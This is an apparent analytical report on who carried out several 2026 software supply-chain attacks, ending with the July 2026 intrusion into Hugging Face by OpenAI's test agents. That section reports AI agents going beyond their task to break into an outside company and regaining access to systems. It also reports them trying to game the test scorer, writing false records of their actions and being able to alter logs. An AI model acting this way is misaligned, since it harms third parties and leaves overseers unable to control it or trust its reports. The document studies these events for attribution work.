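
Shared encryption keys could be much better evidence if it were clear which attacks shared them. On 4 June, OX Security called the operators "TeamPCP copycats" and noted that the code contained the same public keys as "the previous attack". Pluto takes this to mean the Red Hat attack three days earlier. If so, the keys connect two Miasma attacks but are not evidence for or against TeamPCP's involvement.

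If OX meant one of TeamPCP's own attacks in May, the keys would seriously weaken the theory that a separate group ran Miasma, because TeamPCP could read whatever Miasma stole and an independent group couldn't. A lazy copycat might leave TeamPCP's key in place, but Miasma's operators had added a good deal to the worm, including a way to plant instructions in the settings of 13 AI coding tools. People who did that much work would be unlikely to forget to make the stolen data readable to themselves.

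Anyone who kept copies of the files can check this by comparing the keys in the Red Hat and TanStack packages. SafeDep found that Miasma uses the same encryption format as earlier campaigns, but that doesn't answer the question, because the format comes with the source code and the key is a setting.

#### A stolen account at Microsoft

A contributor's account that attackers compromised on 19 May provides one clue that can't have come from the source code. Someone used the account to insert a backdated change into a Microsoft project called durabletask, and on 5 June GitHub disabled 73 Microsoft repositories within 105 seconds. Pluto includes the incident among Miasma's campaigns, but thinks it more likely that someone reused a credential from the May attack than that Miasma stole one itself.

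If TeamPCP carried out the May attack, then Miasma's operators had a credential that TeamPCP stole. They could have been members of TeamPCP, bought the credential, or received it from a partner, but they could also have been strangers who found it. SafeDep reports that Miasma posts its victims' GitHub tokens publicly, encrypted with a key written into the program, so anyone with the program can read them. If the May malware handled tokens the same way, having one would be weak evidence of a link to TeamPCP.

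| Explanation | What fits it | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| A separate group used the released code | The statement of 8 June, new names, heavy changes to the worm | Different public keys from TeamPCP's, and stolen data used by people with no contact with the group |
| TeamPCP, or some of its members, used a new name | The FBI's listing, the possible reuse of a credential from May | TeamPCP's key in the Red Hat packages, or drafts of Miasma on a member's computer |
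| Outsiders ran the attacks and sold the access to TeamPCP | The contest and the group's offer to buy access | Payments, contest entries or messages between the two |

A separate group is somewhat more likely than a rebranding, but confidence in that should be low. The FBI may have unpublished evidence, and "deployed by TeamPCP" could loosely cover people who worked for the group or sold to it. Seized devices could quickly change this assessment, because Miasma's source code and design notes were on someone's computer before 8 June, and a dated draft would be strong evidence of who wrote it.

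Copies of Miasma then appeared. Phoenix Security's *Miasma/Hades Variant Hits LeoPlatform* describes a later variant with new public keys, which OX Security took as a sign of a different operator. If two attacks use the same key, the same party could probably read the data stolen in both, but a new key is weaker evidence of a different operator because an operator can change keys at any time. Phoenix Security's article calls the earlier attacks "TeamPCP-attributed", so someone who reads it first would think the question of who ran Miasma had been settled.

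### PCPJack: a worm that removed TeamPCP's tools

PCPJack poses the opposite problem, because it removes TeamPCP's software from the systems it infects. According to an analysis by Alex Delamotte of SentinelOne, reported in Infosecurity Magazine, the worm spreads through exposed cloud systems and, after this removal, steals credentials from Docker, Kubernetes, Redis, Ray and other services. Because it mines no cryptocurrency and removes TeamPCP's mining functions, Delamotte infers that the operator wanted to profit from the credentials through fraud, extortion or resale.

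Delamotte suggests that whoever is behind PCPJack "could be a former operator who is deeply familiar with the group's tooling". Her reasons are that PCPJack attacks many of the services that TeamPCP attacked in December 2025, and that the publicity of early 2026 reportedly led to changes in the group's membership. Someone who had left or been expelled would know what to delete and might want to delete it out of resentment.

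A business rival might have done the same without a grudge, just as attackers on the Ray clusters killed one another's miners. A credential thief has a practical motive, because a competitor's noisy miner may alert the owner, who then cleans the machine and changes the passwords.

The rival wouldn't have needed inside knowledge either. Security companies had published TeamPCP's file names, servers and methods by February 2026, and the group's scripts were also on thousands of hijacked machines, where any other intruder could read them. TeamPCP chose Docker, Redis and Kubernetes for the same reason other attackers do, because owners often leave them open to the internet, so the overlap in targets is modest evidence at best.

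A third possibility is that TeamPCP, or part of it, was removing old tools before returning under another name. This would explain the thorough knowledge of the tools, but not why the group needed a worm when it could have commanded machines under its control to delete the files.

The list of items PCPJack deletes could help decide between these explanations. If the list contains only items from published reports or from files on victims' machines, a careful outsider could have compiled it. If PCPJack looks for a tool that TeamPCP built but never used, or logs in to TeamPCP's relays with a password that wasn't stored on any victim's machine, its author almost certainly had help from inside TeamPCP. Google's undercover analyst may have seen who left the group and on what terms, and investigators could compare those names with the accounts that rented PCPJack's servers.

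The evidence supports little more than Delamotte's suggestion that PCPJack's author "could be" a former TeamPCP member. The author had studied TeamPCP closely, but probably many more people had done that than had left the group.

### ChainDrop and the later worms

On 4 August 2026, three weeks before the arrests, an attacker took over the GitHub account of the developer who maintains keyv, a small data-storage library. Hive Pro's *ChainDrop* reports that keyv is downloaded about 155 million times a week. StepSecurity, which named the resulting worm ChainDrop, counted 444 infected packages and 2,212 malicious versions in under four hours. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Ongoing npm Supply Chain Attack Affecting Keyv and Related Packages ("Shai-Hulud" Worm)* reports more than 1,300 versions, though the difference may only reflect when each organisation stopped counting.

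Integrity360 calls ChainDrop a descendant of Mini Shai-Hulud and says that its attribution to TeamPCP is unconfirmed, and Hive Pro also considers the question unresolved. OffSeq's *Tracking Shai-Hulud*, which reproduces an entry from the threat database AlienVault, describes ChainDrop as a "worm variant of Mini Shai-Hulud linked to TeamPCP". The last phrase could refer to either ChainDrop or Mini Shai-Hulud. If the writer meant Mini Shai-Hulud, the sentence is correct and uncontroversial, but a person or program copying it into another database could easily turn it into an attribution of ChainDrop.

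ChainDrop's use of the Ethereum blockchain gives investigators a better way to trace its operator than its code does. The worm looks up its current server's address in a smart contract, a small program stored on the blockchain. Normally only the holder of a particular private key can change that address, and every change is public and dated. Investigators can also follow the cryptocurrency that paid for the contract. A link between those funds and one of TeamPCP's wallets would be stronger evidence of TeamPCP's involvement than any amount of shared code.

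The contract could also help attribute a more recent case. On 8 October, researchers found a malicious release of the software kit for Tensorlake, a platform for running AI agents in isolated environments. Mishcon de Reya's *Shai-Hulud Burrows Into The Software Supply Chain* (2026) reports that the package was caught about 11 minutes after publication and that the security company Socket noticed similarities to ChainDrop, including the use of an Ethereum contract. If the two worms use the same contract, whoever controls it can direct the machines infected by either worm. If they use different contracts, anyone who had read the August reports could have produced the resemblance.

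In early September, between those two attacks and 111 days after the AntV wave, someone uploaded four npm packages containing the AntV worm. Eriksen found that the hash was identical, so this was the same file used in May and not a new build. That doesn't mean the AntV attackers had returned, because the infected packages had been public and anyone could have kept one. The two defendants were both in custody that week, so neither could have uploaded the packages by hand, although one of them could have left a script running. Any data the worm stole would have gone wherever the AntV attackers had set it to go in May, whether or not they were still collecting it.

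Other campaigns of 2026 show that shared methods are weak evidence of a shared author. IlSoftware.it's *GitHub, il malware si nasconde dove la ricerca non guarda* describes Megalodon, which affected more than 5,500 GitHub repositories, as a different operation from Mini Shai-Hulud, and names no author for it. Both campaigns abused developers' credentials and automatic publishing, as did nearly every attack on open-source packages that year. An analyst who grouped intrusions on that basis would have to include the Axios compromise, which CrowdStrike attributes to North Korea.

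The article is mainly about testmetest, a worm that became known in October. It shares some of Miasma's techniques, such as running its code through the Bun software and starting from a file that npm reads during installation. SafeDep at first thought the worm had reached only the attackers' own accounts. The security company JFrog then found it in 42 repositories with 11 legitimate owners and traced some of the activity back to July. Miasma's source code had been public since June, so someone unconnected with Miasma could have copied it even by July.

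## Axios and Mastra: attributing attacks to states

On 31 March 2026, four days after the compromise of Telnyx, attackers published two malicious versions of Axios, a JavaScript package for sending web requests. Some early analyses connected the attack with TeamPCP, but Google and Microsoft soon attributed it to North Korea. In June, Microsoft attributed the hijack of Mastra, a framework for building AI agents, to the same North Korean group. Both attributions depend on linking a group of hackers to a government, which the TeamPCP investigation didn't need to do.

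### Why Axios looked like TeamPCP's work

*North Korea-Nexus Threat Actor Compromises Widely Used Axios NPM Package* (Larsen, Lenz and colleagues, 2026), Google's report on the attack, dates it to between 00:21 and 03:20 UTC. The attackers had taken over a maintainer's npm account and changed its email address to one of their own. They left the Axios code alone but added a dependency, plain-crypto-js, which npm installs automatically with Axios. Its installation script downloaded a backdoor for Windows, macOS or Linux. According to Microsoft (2026), the attackers had first published a harmless version of plain-crypto-js to give it a history.

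TeamPCP was an obvious suspect because it had just compromised five sets of widely used software in nine days and held npm publishing tokens that it had stolen through Trivy. United Nations University wrote that early analysis suggested a possible connection to the group's campaign. The SANS Internet Storm Center covered Axios in its series on TeamPCP and reported on 1 April that the attribution was narrowing.

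According to the security company Field Effect, SANS analysts also suggested that TeamPCP might be selling other groups the access it had gained earlier. North Koreans could still have carried out the Axios attack, using access bought from TeamPCP. TeamPCP did sell access, so the idea was reasonable. But The Hacker News (2026) later reported similar methods in the Axios and Mastra attacks, and Mastra's attackers tricked an employee on a call. If Axios's attackers tricked its maintainer the same way, they did not need a token from TeamPCP.

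### What separated the campaigns

Datadog Security Labs found that the methods used against Axios didn't match TeamPCP's and concluded with "reasonable confidence" that the campaigns were unrelated. This difference is only moderate evidence, since TeamPCP changed its methods several times in those nine days. The stronger evidence is that neither Google's nor Microsoft's list of Axios indicators includes TeamPCP's canister or domains, and that the backdoor resembles one Google had already attributed to someone else.

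Google may also have had evidence that it didn't publish. Its undercover analyst entered TeamPCP's private chat in March. If that was before the Axios attack, the analyst could have seen whether members discussed it. Google's Axios report lists Austin Larsen, who later described the undercover operation, first among its authors, but it doesn't mention the chat.

Some later accounts distinguished the two campaigns but misclassified one of them. 1898 & Co.'s *March 2026 Developer Supply Chain Attack Wave* describes both TeamPCP and the Axios attackers as "nation-state-aligned" actors. There is good evidence that TeamPCP stole credentials for profit. Its wiper was aimed at Iran, but there is no public evidence that the group worked for a government.

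### The case for a North Korean cluster

Google attributes the Axios attack to UNC1069, which it describes as a financially motivated group with a link to North Korea. Google's best published evidence is the backdoor, WAVESHAPER.V2, which Larsen and colleagues consider a direct successor to UNC1069's earlier WAVESHAPER. The new version sends data in a different format and accepts more commands. But both versions receive their server's address when they start, check for instructions in the same way and save further malware in the same folders. Both also use the same uncommon text to identify themselves to the server as Internet Explorer 8 on Windows XP, which WAVESHAPER.V2 does even on a Mac.

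A copycat who had studied the older backdoor could have imitated these habits. Without its source code, though, the copycat would have had to rebuild the program in the same style, which is much more work than downloading TeamPCP's published worm. The resemblance would be stronger if the two backdoors shared unpublished code, but Google's published comparison covers only their behavior.

Microsoft attributes the Axios attack to Sapphire Sleet, its name for a North Korean state group. It says the group owned the malware's command domain, sfrclak.com, and that the account behind plain-crypto-js was connected to the group's infrastructure. Microsoft owns GitHub, which runs npm, so it was well placed to examine that account, but it hasn't published the records.

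| Evidence | Published by | Can an outsider check it? |
|---|---|---|
| The backdoor resembles an older one | Google | Yes, with copies of both programs |
| A VPN server that UNC1069 had used also connected to the Axios command server | Google | No, because Google gives neither the address nor the connection logs |
| UNC1069 had used other servers on the same hosting network | Google | Partly, since Google lists one suspected address |
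| The group owned the command domain | Microsoft | No, without the registration or payment records |
| The account behind plain-crypto-js had a link to the group | Microsoft | No, without npm's records |
| The command server was at Hostwinds, a company the group often uses | Microsoft | Yes, but Hostwinds has many other customers |

The VPN evidence also depends on details that only Google has. AstrillVPN is a commercial service, so unrelated customers may use the same VPN server. A login from the VPN with an administrator's password, just after someone set up the command server, would be far more incriminating than a single visit to the command server's public address.

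Microsoft lists the command server's address as 142.11.206.73 among its indicators, but elsewhere in the same post tells defenders to look for 142.11.206.72. An analyst who started from the second address could end up investigating an unrelated Hostwinds customer.

### How many Mastra packages, and how fast?

The Mastra attack followed eleven weeks later, on 17 June. An attacker used an employee's npm account to republish almost all of the project's packages with a new dependency, easy-day-js, which imitated the popular date library dayjs.

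Many reports say the Mastra attack hit about 144 packages in 88 minutes. The 88-minute figure comes from *Mastra npm Supply Chain Attack* (Likhith, 2026), a StepSecurity report that counts more than 140 packages between 01:12 and 02:39 UTC. *Over 140 Popular Mastra npm Packages Hit by Supply Chain Attack* (Makari) gives 141 packages in 45 minutes, while Wiz gives 116 in 27 minutes. The Hacker News revised its count to 145.

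These figures describe the same burst of publishing, and some analysts counted before it had ended. Corneci (2026), in *A Forgotten Contributor Account Compromised the Entire Mastra npm Package Scope*, prefers 142, the number of packages Mastra re-released to replace the malicious versions. That is a good estimate of the damage, although a project could also re-release a package the attacker had missed. At 144 packages in 88 minutes, the attacker published one about every 37 seconds, almost certainly with a script, so the speed doesn't suggest a large team.

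Likhith's post also includes a passage advertising StepSecurity's products, which describes 57 packages from an attack on 3 June and refers to "this Miasma campaign". The passage seems to be left over from an earlier post, but it could lead a reader or an automated search to mistakenly link the Mastra attack to the Miasma worm.

### The forgotten account that wasn't forgotten

According to Mastra's incident report, quoted by The Hacker News, the account used in the break-in belonged to a current employee. Corneci instead attributed the break-in to a former contributor whose publishing rights nobody had revoked. The employee received a message from a hijacked LinkedIn account, joined a call that Mastra (2026) later described as a fake Teams call, and clicked a suspicious link. The project required two-factor authentication but had mistakenly allowed access tokens to bypass it.

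The correction also affects the attribution. Anyone might find or buy an old password, but Microsoft's Axios post of 1 April had already described Sapphire Sleet using LinkedIn and fake meeting links to approach its victims. Microsoft published that description before the Mastra attack, so it can't have tailored it to fit. Other criminals also use fake meetings, so the match supports the attribution but doesn't prove it.

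### Was it the same group?

Corneci noticed that the Mastra attack closely resembled the Axios attack but declined to attribute it on that basis. Kirill Boychenko of the security company Socket told The Hacker News that the pattern of the operation was the strongest sign of who was responsible. On 19 June, Microsoft (2026) attributed the Mastra attack to Sapphire Sleet with high confidence.

| Feature | Axios, March | Mastra, June |
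|---|---|---|
| Malicious dependency | plain-crypto-js, imitating crypto-js | easy-day-js, imitating dayjs |
| Preparation | A harmless version first | A harmless version first |
| Windows startup entry | "MicrosoftUpdate", which runs system.bat | The same |
| Name of a Windows component | Extension.SubRoutine | The same |
| Text identifying the malware to its server | Internet Explorer 8 on Windows XP | The same |
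| Hosting company | Hostwinds | Hostwinds |

Google and Microsoft had published all the Axios details by 1 April, so a copycat had eleven weeks to reproduce them. However, few copycats would match so many small details unless they wanted to frame someone.

The server addresses are slight further evidence of a link between the two attacks. Google's Axios report lists 23.254.167.216 as suspected UNC1069 infrastructure, and Mastra's two command servers, 23.254.164.92 and 23.254.164.123, are in the same range of 1,024 addresses. This is consistent with one customer repeatedly using the same hosting company, but the company can also give neighbouring addresses to unrelated customers.

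Microsoft's strongest evidence is a second backdoor that the operator used the initial malware to install on some victims' machines. It came from teams.onweblive.org, a domain that imitates Microsoft's meeting service. Microsoft says Sapphire Sleet had used this backdoor and its command infrastructure in earlier campaigns. A copycat could obtain the backdoor but would have to gain control of the group's servers to use them.

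Microsoft doesn't identify those earlier campaigns or say which servers they shared with the Mastra attack. If Axios is the only one, the evidence shows that the same people attacked Axios and Mastra, and the link to North Korea depends on the Axios investigation. If the same server was also used in older thefts, the Mastra attack is linked to the group independently of Axios. Mastra's statement that the attack "appears to trace back" to North Korea doesn't settle this, because it came a week after Microsoft's announcement and may repeat it.

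The public evidence justifies moderate confidence that the Axios attackers also hijacked Mastra. Microsoft's high confidence may be right, but it depends on records that only Microsoft can examine.

### From a cluster to a government

Google and Microsoft make different claims about North Korea's role. Google's report refers to a "North Korea-nexus" group, and the company's chief analyst, John Hultquist, told The Hacker News (2026) that it was a "suspected North Korean threat actor". Microsoft calls Sapphire Sleet a "North Korean state actor", the only one of these terms that clearly means the hackers work for the government.

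Attackers who steal money may still be working for a state. The security company Sophos found traces in the Axios attack that match NICKEL GLADSTONE, a state-sponsored group that it says raises revenue for the North Korean regime. But an interest in cryptocurrency is weak evidence of state involvement, because ordinary criminals steal it too, and TeamPCP's LiteLLM malware also searched for wallets.

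Tracing stolen cryptocurrency to government-controlled accounts would be much stronger evidence of state involvement. Neither Google nor Microsoft traced any stolen money in its report on these attacks. When Sophos published its findings, it had seen no follow-on activity after the Axios infections, so there may have been little money to trace by then.

The malware links the Axios attack to UNC1069, but Google's report on the attack relies on the company's earlier work to link that group to North Korea. If that earlier judgement was wrong, analysts would repeat the mistake whenever they used the same malware to attribute a later attack to North Korea. Testing the North Korea claim therefore requires examining the group's history as well as the Axios attack.

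Criminal indictments provide some of that history. In February 2021, the US Justice Department announced charges against three men it accused of working for North Korea's military intelligence agency and stealing money and cryptocurrency. An indictment can draw on more evidence than a malware report because prosecutors can obtain email accounts and other records from providers. However, these allegations have not been tested at trial. They also predate the Axios attack by five years, so an analyst would still have to show that the same unit carried out the 2026 attack.

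Governments and large technology companies may also have intercepted messages, informants or account records that they can't publish without exposing a source. Such evidence could justify more confidence than the public evidence does, but outsiders can't judge how much more. The best substitute is agreement between organisations with separate sources. Google, Microsoft, Sophos and CrowdStrike all link the Axios attack to North Korea, and each sees different customers and networks. Their agreement is valuable, but the four findings aren't fully independent, because all four companies could examine the same malware and read one another's reports.

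Datadog Security Labs found bugs in the Windows and Linux versions of the Axios backdoor, and the Linux version crashed in containers, where many build pipelines run. These bugs are little reason to doubt the attributions to states, because state hackers also make mistakes, especially when they adapt a Mac program for other systems.

### Do all the names mean the same group?

In its Axios post, Microsoft says that Sapphire Sleet "overlaps" with UNC1069, STARDUST CHOLLIMA, Alluring Pisces, BlueNoroff, CageyChameleon and CryptoCore, but doesn't claim that it is identical to any of them. Google traces UNC1069 back to 2018, while Microsoft has seen Sapphire Sleet since at least March 2020, so the two clusters may not match exactly.

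Hive Pro's *Axios npm Supply Chain Attack* treats the overlapping groups as one. It says UNC1069 is "also tracked as" BlueNoroff, Sapphire Sleet, APT 38 and Stardust Chollima, and places them all under the Lazarus Group, a broad label for North Korean hackers. A reader who relies on this list could blame UNC1069 for every theft that any company has attributed to APT 38, then use those thefts as evidence about Axios.

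The differences matter less if the question is only which country was responsible, because an analyst could choose the wrong North Korean group and still be right about the country. CrowdStrike considered STARDUST CHOLLIMA a more likely culprit than another North Korean group. Boychenko thought the Mastra attack looked more like the Axios attack than like the work of Famous Chollima, a North Korean group that typically poses as a recruiter and sends job seekers malicious coding tests.

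### When AI is the goal

Mastra's attackers probably didn't target it because it is an AI framework. The malware checked browsers for 166 cryptocurrency wallet extensions. The LinkedIn account that contacted the Mastra employee also approached maintainers of other well-known TypeScript packages. Microsoft says Sapphire Sleet is mainly interested in cryptocurrency and the technology behind it.

Likhith points out that Mastra's users often keep API keys for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on their machines. He expected the second stage of the malware to steal such keys, but Microsoft's later analysis of that stage lists wallets, browser history and details of the machine. The operator could run any command on an infected computer and so may have taken API keys from some victims. Such theft would show that the keys were useful, perhaps for resale, but not that the attackers chose Mastra to get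 them.

A spy targeting AI research may instead want a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), the code and data used to train it, unpublished results or plans for new hardware. The best evidence of this aim would be an instruction from whoever ordered the theft. Without one, analysts can look at what the intruder searched for, copied and ignored. Someone who searches for the internal name of an unreleased model, takes its weights and leaves customer data and wallets alone was probably after the model. Repeated efforts to get back into the same research team's accounts after losing access would also suggest this aim.

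The victim's business is much weaker evidence of a state's involvement, because AI companies hold money, customer records and cloud credentials that would attract any thief. Even the theft of AI material may be incidental, as in the Cisco case, where AI products were only part of the stolen code. If an intruder deliberately steals a model, investigators still need evidence that a government ordered the theft or received the files, because a criminal could sell or ransom them.

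Security companies often measure espionage by the share of a country's intrusions that hit a particular industry. CrowdStrike, Google and Microsoft mostly see organisations that buy their products or ask for their help, so these percentages depend partly on who their customers are. As a hypothetical example, suppose that China-linked groups break into 6% of technology companies and 2.25% of other organisations in a year, and that two security companies with 1,000 customers each detect every case among those customers.

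| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Technology customers | 200 | 600 |
| Other customers | 800 | 400 |
| Intrusions at technology customers | 12 | 36 |
| Intrusions at other customers | 18 | 9 |
| Share of intrusions at technology customers | 40% | 80% |

Company B could report that technology companies suffered 80% of China-linked intrusions, twice the share that Company A found, even though the attackers treated both sets of customers the same way. The rates of 6% and 2.25% are better for comparison, but calculating them requires the number of customers in each industry. Even then, the customers may be unusual, for example because organisations that have already had a break-in are more likely to hire investigators.

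Growth figures have a similar problem. If Company A doubles its customers in every industry, it will find twice as many intrusions even if the attackers' activity hasn't changed. Better detection can also raise the count, as can a decision to attribute old, unexplained cases to China. A rise in intrusions at technology companies would be evidence of growing interest in AI only if analysts could also show that intruders were increasingly looking for AI research once inside.

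## Hugging Face, July 2026: an intrusion by AI agents

In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and took control of parts of its production systems. An agent is a language model connected to tools, so it can issue commands, read the results and choose its next step. Investigators traced the attack to OpenAI, rather than to a criminal group or a government. OpenAI had been using the agents to test how well its models could exploit software flaws, but attacking Hugging Face was not part of their task.

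Earlier attackers had used AI for single tasks such as writing code or phishing emails, according to *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026), an article from the news site Axios. Even in GTG-1002, the espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025, people chose the targets and left most of the work to the AI. At Hugging Face, no person chose the target, so identifying the AI agents that carried out the attack didn't settle who was responsible for it.

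### What Hugging Face first believed

On 16 July, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described an intrusion that an autonomous agent system had carried out from start to finish over a weekend. The company recorded more than 17,000 actions across many short-lived sandboxes (isolated computing environments). It thought the agents were running on software made for security research, but it didn't know which model they used. It suggested either a commercial model whose safety rules someone had bypassed or an openly available model without such rules. The company also reported the intrusion to law enforcement.

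Most of this was right. But both suggestions about the model pointed to an outsider misusing it, and Hugging Face didn't mention that a developer might have been running its own model with reduced safeguards. Investigators who followed either suggestion would have looked for a criminal among an AI company's customers, or for someone with enough hardware to run a large open model.

The number of agents involved wasn't clear from the log of actions either. Hugging Face's later reconstruction, quoted in Schneier (2026), *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, covers about 17,600 actions and refers throughout to "the agent". OpenAI's records later showed that hundreds of agents were involved. Some of the activity that Hugging Face initially classed as a decoy may have been other agents' failed attempts.

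### How OpenAI recognised its own agents

Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's technical report on the incident.

| Date | Event | What was known about the source |
|---|---|---|
| 11 to 13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's production systems | Nothing at first |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion | An agent system, with model and operator unknown |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether the intrusion affected its data | OpenAI doesn't suspect its own agents |
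| 19 July | An alert leads OpenAI to unexpected behaviour in a security test | OpenAI sees no link to Hugging Face |
| 20 July | OpenAI asks Hugging Face to replace some stolen credentials | The two companies' records match |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible | The source is public |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its technical report, and METR and Redwood Research publish theirs | Details of the models, the number of agents and their apparent purpose |

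Three matches connected the two investigations. On 20 July, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in someone's account at another service, which OpenAI calls Organization 1. When OpenAI asked Hugging Face to replace the credentials, it learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two of them in response to the break-in. Hugging Face also reported that its investigation had found the same Organization 1 account and the hostname of an OpenAI server.

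The matching credentials, storage account and hostname are hard to explain together without a common source. The credentials alone were modest evidence, because two attackers could have stolen the same ones. So was the storage account, because its credential had leaked and anyone who found it could have used the account. The hostname was stronger evidence, because it belonged to an internal OpenAI server and an unrelated attacker would have had little reason to know it.

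Hugging Face had the victim's records and OpenAI had the attacker's, and neither set alone was enough to attribute the intrusion. OpenAI hasn't said when Hugging Face first noticed the hostname. If the hostname clearly pointed to OpenAI, Hugging Face might eventually have found the source without help.

OpenAI (2026) announced that its security team had discovered the activity "internally". This was true of the activity on OpenAI's own network, but the link to Hugging Face emerged from a conversation with that company. Willison (2026) pointed this out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, after OpenAI described the sequence of events at the Black Hat security conference in August.

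Later evidence confirmed the attribution. Hugging Face reported cutting off the intruders' access on 13 July, and OpenAI's transcripts show its agents losing access then. HiddenLayer's *Field Artifacts from the July 2026 Agent Intrusion* adds evidence from outside both companies' logs, drawing on more than 500 files that the agents had left in public repositories.

OpenAI's admission deserves more weight than a criminal's boast because the company had much to lose by making it, although it also described the attack as involving "state-of-the-art cyber capabilities". The admission and the matching records together justify high confidence that OpenAI's agents carried out the intrusion.

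### What the agents' messages added

METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study the risks of advanced AI, examined more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had exchanged (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). They also had about 1,300 transcripts, which recorded each agent's actions and the reasoning it wrote as it worked. Analysts almost never get this kind of evidence about human attackers.

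OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to work in isolation. About 1,200 of them communicated on an improvised message board, and about 700 of those joined the attack on Hugging Face.

OpenAI attributes the main chain of intrusions to one agent, which was running an unreleased research model. The 700 agents did not each carry out a separate break-in, and some may have taken part only briefly. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model with its safeguards reduced for the test, had a smaller role. One of them ran code on a Hugging Face machine, and others copied a few rows of private data.

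The agents' purpose is less certain than their identity. In July, both companies thought the agents were trying to steal the answers to the test, a set of hacking tasks called ExploitGym. Fortune (2026) quoted Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face as saying the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Wijk and colleagues agree that the agents were trying to cheat, but conclude that their main aim was to learn how the automated scorer worked.

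According to Wijk and colleagues, an agent had to submit a "flag" to pass a task, a piece of data meant to prove that it had exploited a particular flaw. Some tasks were impossible by mistake, but within hours agents had worked out how to produce the flags anyway, so they no longer needed stolen answers. In their written reasoning, however, the agents assumed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained each flag, and they searched Hugging Face for clues about that check. As far as the researchers could tell, OpenAI had never implemented it.

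This explanation is more convincing than the one from July because it is based on the agents' messages, whereas Hugging Face had to infer a purpose from what the agents took. It may not apply to every agent, since some downloaded private files from another hacking benchmark, which could have served either aim. Moderate confidence seems right for the narrower claim about the scorer, and high confidence for the broader claim that the agents wanted a passing score.

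OpenAI requested the investigation and restricted the period it covered, as Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) points out. OpenAI could also remove non-public information, though Wijk and colleagues say they noted any important removal. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. They couldn't read all the records in six days on site, so they sorted them with AI models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models under investigation. The counts of 1,200 and 700 are therefore estimates.

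At least 96 transcripts also contained false records of what an agent had done. The ones that Wijk and colleagues noticed were small tests, and they found no sign that the agents were trying to deceive people rather than the scorer. However, the agents in this intrusion could alter some of OpenAI's logs, which intruders can rarely do to a model provider. Hugging Face's logs and the files in public repositories are valuable partly because they can be used to check OpenAI's logs.

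### The agents against the six criteria

| Criterion | What the agents did |
|---|---|
| Continuity | Worked together for several days, until many runs ended and Hugging Face cut off access |
| Shared control of assets | Shared credentials, tools, a storage account and a channel for commands |
| Coordination between targets | Used accounts and a server belonging to others to reach Hugging Face |
| Division of work | Assigned tasks, recruited helpers and passed results to one another |
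| Target selection | Chose Hugging Face because it might hold material about their test |
| Route to profit or intelligence | Sought information for a better score, with no buyer or sponsor |

The division of work is better documented here than for TeamPCP. Wijk and colleagues estimate that one agent sent about a tenth of all assignments on the message board while it was active. Of 30 agents they picked at random, 9 had received work that came from it. Other agents acted as recruiters, pressing agents near the end of their runs to try experiments that could ruin their own scores. The agents also agreed on signals such as HOLD and VETO to avoid interfering with each other, though these didn't always prevent conflict.

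Continuity is harder to judge. Each agent existed only during its run. Activity fell sharply on 12 July after many runs ended at once, including those of the attack's main coordinators. But credentials and methods could outlast the agents that found them. On 19 July, agents running a different internal model used material left by earlier agents to regain access to an OpenAI system.

Agents at OpenAI had also used leaked Hugging Face credentials more than once in May. The later episode came from an unrelated research project, and OpenAI has no evidence that it was connected to the July attack. An outside analyst who saw the May and July activity could easily have mistaken it for one campaign with two months of preparation, because the source and target were the same. Ruling out a shared purpose would require OpenAI's internal records.

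The agents were organised by most of these criteria, but they weren't an organised group in the sense used for TeamPCP, because there was no group of people behind them. An analyst with only the technical evidence could reasonably have concluded that a professional gang was responsible.

### Who is responsible for an agent's actions?

In the Diamond Model's terms, the agents were the operators in the Hugging Face intrusion, but there was no real customer, because OpenAI wanted to measure what its models could do and stolen answers would have spoiled the measurement. The agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their assigned tasks, which is good evidence that OpenAI hadn't ordered it.

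OpenAI is nevertheless accountable for the attack. It built the models, reduced their safeguards, gave them hacking tasks and ran the computers they worked on. An agent can't compensate a victim or appear in court. Blaming "the model" doesn't help much either, because GPT-5.6 Sol behaves differently for ordinary customers, who use it with its safeguards in place.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed some warnings and failed to act on others. OpenAI's own account supports this. In late May, an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet. On 27 June, responders traced an alert to an ExploitGym test, but on-call staff advised that stopping the test was unnecessary. On 5 July, OpenAI discovered that agents had taken over an internal service. It made some repairs and resumed security tests two days later.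 The attack on Hugging Face began that week.

In OpenAI's defence, it had tried to fix the problem before restarting, and its senior responders didn't yet understand what the messages meant. The company acknowledges that some early signals could have led to a faster response. These facts bear on whether it was careless. Criminal liability for hacking would be harder to establish, because it usually depends on what a person knew or intended.

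OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the models' actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". That may be accurate here, but a criminal could make the same claim after telling an agent to attack someone. Investigators would need the agent's instructions, settings and full transcripts to test such a claim, and would also want to know what the operator did after learning of the attack.

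### Can an AI agent pass for a known group?

Hugging Face recognised from the intruders' behaviour that they were AI agents, but couldn't tell from it whose agents they were. *Synthetic APTs* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2026) claims that AI agents undermine attribution by tactics, techniques and procedures (TTPs) more generally, because anyone with a capable model can now imitate a state-backed group well enough to mislead analysts.

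AI agents imitated five groups listed in MITRE ATT&CK in two simulated networks. One represented a technology company with about 20 machines, and the other a hospital organisation and a government agency with about 15 between them. Every attacker used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with instructions based on one group's ATT&CK entry. A second AI agent defended the network and had 30 minutes to prepare. It used either Opus 4.6 or alias2-mini, a smaller model made by Alias Robotics. There were 20 experiments, one for each combination of group, network and defender.

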